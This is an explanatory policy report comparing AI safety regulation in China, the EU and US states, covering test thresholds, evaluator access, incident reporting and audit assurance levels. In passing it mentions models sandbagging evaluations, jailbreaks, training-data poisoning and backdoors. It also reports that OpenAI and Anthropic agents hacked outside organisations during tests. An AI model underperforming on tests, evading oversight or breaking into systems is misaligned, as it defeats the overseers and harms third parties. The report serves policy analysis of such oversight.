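The Chinese word *anquan* in the standard's title can mean "safety" or "security", and the standard also uses it to cover political control. Eight of the 31 risks are listed as violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, but also promoting terrorism and violence. The bank of questions to refuse needs to cover only these eight risks and nine kinds of discrimination, so it could leave out fraud and privacy. CSET wrote that safety in the draft training-data standard included censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

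The political part of the test may be larger in practice than the published minimum. A Wall Street Journal article from July 2024, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. These figures predate the 2025 standard but are at least ten times the minimums TC260 had published a few months earlier.

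An outsider therefore cannot tell from a pass how secure a model is. A developer could raise its data score by deleting political essays, which would not keep out hackers or poisoned text. Other parts of the standard have a clear security purpose, such as the backdoor checks, the audits of development software and the separation of training computers from those that serve users. Another country could adopt these without the political rules.

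Because of the limit on refusals, a model also cannot pass by refusing all questions about China's political system. It must answer most of the harmless ones without breaking the content rules. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested three Chinese chatbots in simplified Chinese, found that they repeated official positions on the legitimacy of one-party rule and the current leadership. It also found real-time censorship.

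### How models behave on independent tests

The regulator publishes lists of filed services but not their scores, so the best evidence comes from researchers. Cui and colleagues at Tongji University in Shanghai put 2,303 questions to 20 models. Most of the questions came from a test suite by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped draft the standard. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote.

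Five of the 11 foreign models met the compliance threshold, although they were not made for the Chinese market. Claude 4.5 scored 98.3 percent, slightly above Alibaba's Qwen3 at 98.0 percent, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.2 percent. Chinese models did better on average, especially on socialist values and the Chinese constitution, but the gap was small on commercial wrongdoing. Much of the test apparently covers behaviour that developers everywhere try to prevent.

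Cui and colleagues then repeated questions, adding two kinds of pressure one after the other. The table shows the average percentage of acceptable answers.

| Models | No pressure | First kind | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.0 | 98.8 | 90.6 |
| Foreign | 88.6 | 75.4 | 61.4 |

The Chinese models held up much better, but with both kinds of pressure their average was barely above the official pass mark. The additions were simple and fixed, and an expert who adapted to each answer would probably lower the scores further.

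The experiment also showed that the scores are uncertain. Three legal experts independently judged 249 answers, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a borderline model had reached 90 percent.

There is less evidence on refusals. In 2024, *CHiSafetyBench* found that the best Chinese model it tested refused only about 70 percent of risky questions, far below the official minimum of 95 percent. But it used different questions, and only 0.36 percent of that model's responses were harmful, so the low refusal rate did not mean that the model was dangerous. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) found that refusals made up 77.7 percent of the safe responses Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B gave to risky questions about sexual content, and 70.2 percent of those about illegal activities.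 DeepSeek-V3.2 refused less. Neither paper shows whether the models stay below the 5 percent limit on refusing harmless questions.

### Fixed numbers as a way to regulate

With fixed thresholds, a small company can find out what it must do without guessing what a regulator will consider adequate, and officials can process more than a thousand services in much the same way. The EU's duties for the most capable models are more open-ended and leave developers more choice of tests.

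A published pass mark also encourages developers to prepare for the test. Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that specialised agencies now help companies pass. These agencies may improve a model's behaviour in general, or only train it for the kinds of questions that assessors tend to ask.

It is also uncertain how strictly officials apply the rules. In its introduction to the 2025 standard, CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reported that the authorities had removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months, but that some officials worried too much regulation would hold China back.

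In July 2026 the authorities began building their own safety benchmark, which will cover problems such as data leaks and false statements (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). If officials keep its questions secret and change them often, developers will find it harder to train for the test. A benchmark of model answers would still be unlikely to expose a backdoor.

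## The European Union's testing duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to find out what could go wrong and reduce the risk. Unlike China, the EU sets no pass marks for these models. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply with the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models and impose fines through its AI Office.

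### Which models the duties cover

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". This means a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause widespread harm, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights.

Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. For the larger of the first Apertus models, this gives

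6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴,

which is below the threshold. A model with 520 billion weights trained on 11 trillion tokens would need about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed it. The developer must then notify the Commission, but can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so the Commission can also designate a smaller model. It considers factors such as the size of the dataset and the number of registered users. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by issuing an alert, which needs a simple majority, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

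Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing
- to assess and reduce systemic risks
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

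### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not specify who should attack a model, for how long or with what access. The Code of Practice provides some of these details. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has the official text and a list of signatories, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Developers that have not signed must show compliance in another way.

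Independent experts wrote the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). Signatories must always examine four risks: help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale manipulation of people. They must try to draw out a model's full abilities, using at least as much skill as a likely attacker would have, and guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in tests. They must also test whether their safeguards withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning.

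The developer records the results in a Model Report, which the AI Office must normally receive by the time the model goes on sale. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that judgement. The report also includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check the developer's interpretation of the results.

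Five samples will usually miss a rare failure. However, the AI Office can ask for more, and the developer must also include any test runs that strongly influenced its conclusions.

A developer must update the report when something seriously undermines its reasons for releasing the model. If a planned change to the model would do this, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The developer must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless a model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as no riskier than a model already assessed.

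The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for the first report of an incident. They run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

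The developer must then report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

Signatories to the Code must have both their own staff and independent evaluators test a model. "Independent" means that the evaluator does not depend on the developer financially or operationally and is not under the developer's control. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, a period close to the American maximum.

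The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must have no other reason to think it riskier. The comparison applies to each risk separately, so a model that improved only at programming might need an outside evaluation for cyber risks but not for biological ones.

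The second exemption applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the lack of an outside evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

Under the Code, evaluators may get access to a model's internal activity, its written reasoning, relevant training data and a version with the fewest safeguards, depending on what is "appropriate". After release, the developer must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable public version and the version of it with the fewest safeguards, unless the first exemption applies. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

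### Outside checks on security

Every signatory must specify the attackers it intends to defend against. These must include at least dishonest insiders and a criminal group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A signatory must plan for attacks by hostile governments, which have far larger budgets, only if it expects such attacks.

The Code's rules on outside security reviews are weaker than those on outside model evaluations. A signatory needs regular independent reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, and then only as "appropriate". Any large developer can argue that its staff have enough expertise. Significant European banks, by contrast, must always use external testers for their compulsory red-team tests. The Code's signatories must carry out "frequent" red teaming of their networks and physical security, but they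 don't have to use outsiders. If a signatory has had an outside review, its Model Report must include it as far as confidentiality allows.

The security rules also require developers to check training data for signs of tampering, though they prescribe no method and allow an alternative that achieves the same aim. A developer can skip the whole security commitment, including this check, for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model, but not for poisoning, because a backdoor in the weaker model would still endanger its users.

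### An enforcement case, step by step

If a developer reports that its model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, and researchers then publish an easy jailbreak, the AI Office would probably first ask for documents. It could also hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's tests and safeguards.

If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which sets out this power, requires a request for access to state its purpose, legal basis and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

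The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies that the Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and can inspect and change the system while it runs. The Commission can demand the same access as the developer's employees, or more if the evaluation requires it. The developer may not impose limits that seriously hinder the work. For example, it could not let an automatic account ban stop the testers after a few attempts.

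The Commission can also have the developer switch off any logging of the testers' activity, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions and train the model to handle them before the evaluation ended.

Outside experts can do the testing for the Commission. Before appointing one, the Commission considers whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It also considers any earlier evaluations for the Commission and any contracts with developers during at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. An automatic ban would exclude many of the most experienced testers, since firms such as FAR.AI and Irregular have tested models for OpenAI. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

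If the tests confirm the problem, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. A Commission spokesman said in September 2026 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law.

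Before imposing a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask for more time. It can see the documents cited in the findings, with secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file on the developer's behalf, but they may not pass on its contents.

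The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion.

The regulation sets no deadline for finishing a case. The Commission normally has five years from the offence to impose a fine, but each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time in court. By then the model would be long obsolete, so the powers to test a model and keep it off the market probably matter more for safety than the fine.

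### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings that could result in a fine. The publicly described steps are requests for information, which do not always lead to proceedings.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and what developers do with the evaluators' recommendations. A developer that ignores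 a request can receive a second one, then a fine if it still does not answer.

In October 2026, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations during tests (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

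The case may show whether the Act covers incidents like these. Lawyers argue that it does not, because it exempts research and testing before release. The Code, which both companies signed, covers development before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could act against a weak safeguard in a public product but might be unable to punish a developer whose unreleased model broke into somebody else's computers.

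The AI Office may also have too few people. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### What the public summary of training data reveals

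Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, even if the model poses no systemic risk. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright owners, but it can also help security auditors. The Commission issued a template for it in July 2025.

| Type of data | What the summary gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones | Checksums of the copies used |
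| Web crawls | Names of the crawlers, collection dates and the largest 10 percent of domains | Individual pages and most of the smaller domains |
| Licensed archives | Whether the developer used any | The terms and contents of each licence |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used any, and from what kind of service | How the developer screened it |
| Model-written text | Names of models that wrote it, if they are on the market | The text itself |

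If researchers discover a poisoned public dataset, a company that uses a model can check the summary to see whether the developer trained on it. An auditor can also compare the crawl dates with the date an attacker took over a website. A match is a useful lead, but it does not show that the poisoned pages got through the developer's filters.

A domain's absence from the list is very weak evidence that the developer did not use its data. If a crawl covered 10 million domains, the summary could name only the largest million. Smaller companies can list even fewer. If an attacker bought a few small, expired domains, the summary would probably omit them. The template also does not require the results of any checks for poisoning, so an auditor would still need the developer's internal provenance records.

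Euractiv found that many developers' summaries were thin or missing. Later, in August, the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the form, how they comply with copyright rules.

### The duty to resist data poisoning

Article 15 of the Act directly addresses data poisoning, but it applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Where appropriate, providers of these systems must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks that extract confidential information.

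The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed this duty along with the other high-risk rules. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

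The duty falls on the company that provides the high-risk system, which may have built it on another company's model. A firm that sells hiring software can check its own fine-tuning examples, but it usually cannot inspect the model's pretraining text. It will have to rely on the model developer's documentation, detectors that often fail on unfamiliar models, and limits on what its product can do. The phrase "where appropriate" may therefore come to require only what a firm can do with very little information.

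### Whether "appropriate" access is too vague

Critics object that the Code lets developers decide how much access evaluators need. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, but sets no minimum level of access. A developer that lets evaluators examine a model's internal activity and one that offers little more than the public interface could both say they had complied. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares testing through the interface alone to doing biology without a microscope.

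The exemptions draw similar criticism. The European think tank interface recommended outside assessment by default, unless a four-week search finds no qualified assessor. The Code's extra exemption for similar models could also let a whole series go without outside evaluation. If a developer finds no evaluator for one model, completes its own assessment and judges the risks acceptable, that model can then serve as the reference for later ones.

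Defenders of the Code can reply that testing methods change quickly and a fixed list of access rights would soon be out of date. They can also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which notes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments and that technical standards are lacking. The exemption for similar models lets these few evaluators concentrate on models with new abilities. A developer's new flagship will rarely qualify for it, because it normally scores higher than its predecessor.

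The shortage of evaluators justifies some exemptions, but not leaving access undefined. The Code could set a minimum level of access and still let evaluators ask for more. For example, it could guarantee that they can train a copy of the model on the developer's servers, since training restored hidden abilities in the British sandbagging experiment. The Commission has already listed possible kinds of access for its own evaluations, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the draft list as a step towards more rigorous testing. The list does not apply to evaluators whom developers choose.

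The AI Office has started to fill the gap by developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which it discussed with 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In January 2027 it will hold a workshop on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission asks what these evaluators should be allowed to see, how long they should stay and when a developer may delay or redact their findings. The answers could lead to a clearer standard, but at the end of 2026 developers still had wide discretion.

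### Whether the duties cost too much or expose secrets

Developers have reason to worry about the work involved and the risk of leaks. The Model Report covers a model's design, its training method and the developer's plans for the next six months, and the AI Office receives it without redactions except where national security law requires them. Each person with deep access to a model also gives thieves another possible way to steal it.

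The Code reduces the burden by applying its safety chapter only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk. These developers need not repeat assessments that are still valid, and smaller companies can write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help. Developers must still pay for a full assessment before each major release, but the cost will probably be small compared with that of training a frontier model.

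Evaluators also do not need to take the weights away, since they can work at the developer's offices, on its hardware or through a restricted connection. The Code requires evaluators to have security procedures and protect commercial secrets, and public versions of the reports can omit sensitive details.

The risk of leaks from the Commission is harder to dismiss. The AI Office will hold reports on the weaknesses of most leading Western models, which makes it an attractive target for spies. The Act requires it to protect this information but does not prescribe particular defences. The power to switch off logging creates another risk, because an intruder who stole a tester's credentials could also use the model unmonitored. The Commission could reduce this risk by testing on the developer's hardware and keeping its own log, which the developer could see after the evaluation.

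## Illinois's yearly independent audits and the American proposals that follow them

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the law makes no exception for a developer that cannot find an auditor. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois was the third state to pass a broad law on frontier AI and the first to require independent audits.

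### Which developers need an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. A model with 520 billion weights trained on 11 trillion tokens would exceed the EU threshold but reach about a third of the Illinois one.

Only "large" developers need an audit, meaning those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up that has trained a powerful model but has little revenue is therefore exempt from the audit, though it must still publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents.

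The Act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents to which a model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Most fraud and privacy leaks fall outside it.

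From 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it controls models that its own staff use. Training data is not one of the ten, so a developer need not say where its data came from or how it looks for poisoned text, even though a backdoor could defeat the safeguards in its framework.

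The incident rules have a similar gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A foreign government could therefore steal a developer's best model, and the developer would not have to report the theft to Illinois until someone was hurt or killed. The EU's Code requires developers to report any theft of weights within five days.

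### What the auditor examines, and who sees the report

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who know about the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the findings.

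The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. The Act does not mention staff interviews or access to the models, so an auditor might have to negotiate for either. It also does not require red teaming, and an audit based entirely on documents might comply.

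In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority. The report lists the audit's methods, staff and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.

The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It chooses the redactions, which may protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify them. Such redactions are reasonable in the public version, but the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General receive the redacted copy too, and the developer can withhold the same passages even if they ask to see the report. For example, a developer could justify removing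 a finding that an intruder could copy the model's weights.

Officials may sometimes get the full text by other means, since the Act exempts unredacted reports in their possession from public-records requests. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was clearer about officials' access. It would have required a yearly audit and given the Attorney General a right to read the unredacted report. The Legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

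Illinois's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the Act if, for example, it skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework. A $1 million fine is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, whereas the EU can fine developers up to 3 percent. The Act gives officials no power to withdraw a model after a bad audit.

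### Checking a developer against its own promises

*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, describes the Act as a move from disclosure to independent verification. That is true, but the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework. The Act lists the subjects the framework must cover without setting a minimum standard for any of them.

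In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made this objection to the California law that Illinois copied, pointing out that a company could say it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. Under the Illinois law, developers must justify a material change within 30 days, but nobody has to approve it.

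Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its contractors' platforms for eleven months. An auditor could catch such a failure by comparing the developer's framework with the settings on each platform, but only if the developer had promised in the framework to run the filters wherever outsiders use the model. If the promise covered only the public product, the auditor would have no deviation to report. An auditor can also confirm that a developer ran its biology tests before a release and that the right manager saw the results, but has no mandate to fail the developer because the tests were too easy.

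The arrangement may even reward vagueness, because a promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a promise to test every model for 20 days. Public pressure partly counters this, since customers, investors and rivals can read the frameworks. The Act also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that describes weak safeguards as strong risks breaking the law.

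Even when a developer's promises are clear, the result of an audit depends on how much the auditor checks, and the Act leaves the sample size to the auditor. If a developer made 200 safety decisions in a year and four of them violated its framework, an auditor who examined 20 at random would have about a 35 percent chance of finding at least one violation. Examining 100 would raise the chance to 94 percent.

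### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says |
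| AAL-2 | Several months, $1 million or more | Partial access to the internals of key systems, logs, some training data, safety documents and staff | That the samples are typical and nobody is deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | All weights and training data, computing records and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
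| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus the hardware and short-notice inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat |

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities in models that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps in a company's paperwork. METR, which evaluates frontier models, carried out one of the first such audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

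At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and compare what staff say with written policy. They also check that the model they examine is the one customers use. These checks can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud.

AAL-3 auditors could examine anything and would watch major decisions as the company made them. They would also account for its computing power. If declared training and customer use explained only nine-tenths of the work the company's chips had done, the auditors would ask about the rest. At the stricter AAL-4, auditors would assume that the company was rich, determined and trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need this level to verify an AI agreement between the United States and China.

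In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not yet feasible. AAL-3 requires reliable records linking each model to the computing that produced it, along with automatic monitoring across the whole company. AAL-4 also requires chips that can generate proof of what they have run, and ways to detect tampering with those chips. The necessary institutions are missing too. At AAL-3, auditors would take no money from the company, and an oversight body would read their full reports and inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

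### The level an Illinois audit could reach

The Illinois Act does not specify an assurance level, and its minimum requirements are closest to AAL-1. That level would suit the Act's purpose poorly, because the main legal question is whether a developer's practice matches its documents, and Brundage and colleagues list gaps between the two among the things an AAL-1 audit cannot detect. An auditor needs something like AAL-2 to detect them.

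The Act allows an AAL-2 audit, and its requirement for a detailed assessment of internal controls favors one. Brundage and colleagues expected this level to be practical by the middle of 2026, well before the first Illinois audits. An auditor could reasonably refuse to sign a report without interviews. But a developer can choose a less demanding auditor, and the Act lacks AAL-2's stricter safeguards for independence, such as waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

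An Illinois audit cannot reach AAL-3 while the developer pays the auditor. Readers can therefore expect it to find sloppiness, but a clean report is not evidence that nobody is hiding anything. This is especially true for training data, because even at AAL-2 auditors see only part of it, and a few hundred poisoned documents could easily lie outside that part.

Cost is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for the companies covered. A $1 million audit would take 0.2 percent of the revenue of a developer just above the threshold. The maximum fine for a first violation is about the price of an AAL-2 audit, so it is also small relative to revenue and a weak deterrent. Damage to its reputation would be a greater risk than the fine for a developer that skipped an audit.

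### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frameworks, public reports on new models and incident reports, but not audits. SB 53 originally required independent audits starting in 2030. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill's sponsors removed them, among other changes, to address opponents' concerns. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents in California, compared with three days in Illinois.

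New York also amended its RAISE Act. The version the legislature first passed required "reasonable" safety protocols, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. That standard would have let a court judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended act as following the same template as the California and Illinois laws.

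In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that assess AI systems, while AB 1405 sets up a state registry of auditors. Audits appear to remain voluntary, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. CIO Dive describes outside testing as something businesses "may seek out", and an official analysis of SB 813 from July noted that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent audits.

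An early version of AB 1405 shows how such rules could help when reports are redacted. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would have required auditors to keep clients' information confidential but allowed them to disclose it in response to an official inquiry from a regulator. A regulator who suspected that a developer had redacted something important could then have asked the auditor directly.

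### The FRONTIER Act and licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would combine an audit like Illinois's with a more demanding review. The yearly audit would check whether developers follow their own frameworks. Much of the wording is almost identical to the Illinois Act's, but the auditor would have an explicit right of access to staff and systems as well as documents. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so developers could no longer write ones that commit them to almost nothing.

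The bill would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. This would include many well-funded companies whose revenue is too low to meet Illinois's threshold.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It would then judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough.

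The verifier would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it will carry out any recommended corrections, and the verifier would have a further seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report this within seven days. For an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

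The bill's definition of "good enough" is difficult to apply. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that killed 100,000 people, the expected loss would be ten lives a year, which the verifier would have to weigh against benefits such as faster medical research. Nobody can estimate either the risk or the benefits with much confidence, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

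A verifier that approved inadequate safeguards could lose its licence, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. But the bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection might persuade more firms to become verifiers, but it would leave losing a licence as the main penalty for careless work.

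### Evaluators assigned by the state

On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office (2026) announced California's AB 1, the *ASSURE Act*, under which developers would no longer choose who checks them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the state would assign evaluators to oversee large frontier developers. The developers would have to assess severe threats before using a model internally and before releasing it. The state's emergency office could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

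Bauer-Kahan wants independent evaluation "at every step", from development to deployment. Evaluators could hardly do this from outside, because much of the work would be on models that the public cannot use. They would need something like the long-term access that the European Commission is considering for embedded evaluators.

A companion bill, SB 27, would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power between research, customers and reducing risk. An independent party would have to verify these figures, which would move American practice towards the computing records that AAL-3 requires. The bill would also let the state limit how much computing power developers use for frontier research, so it is likely to meet much stronger opposition.

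In *RTFB*, a close reading of both bills, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports AB 1, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems. They had only just introduced the bill, so its details may change considerably.

| Law or bill | Outside check | Who picks the checker | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | None required | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit | Developer | Did the developer follow its framework? |
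| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Yearly audit | Developer | Did it follow a framework that meets federal minimums? |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | Licensed review, at least twice a year | Developer, from licensed firms | Are the safeguards adequate? |
| California AB 1 | Continuing oversight | State | Has it assessed and addressed severe threats? |

### Who pays the auditors, and whether there are enough

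Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result stops developers from paying auditors more for a favorable audit, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still faces commercial pressure to please the developer. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could sell the same developer other services.

AI auditors in Illinois do not answer to a separate oversight board, as American financial auditors do. This weakens the usual defense of letting developers pay their own auditors, which is that public companies do the same and investors still find the audits useful. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and want governments to explore other ways of paying auditors. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, so it could collect the audit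 fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself.

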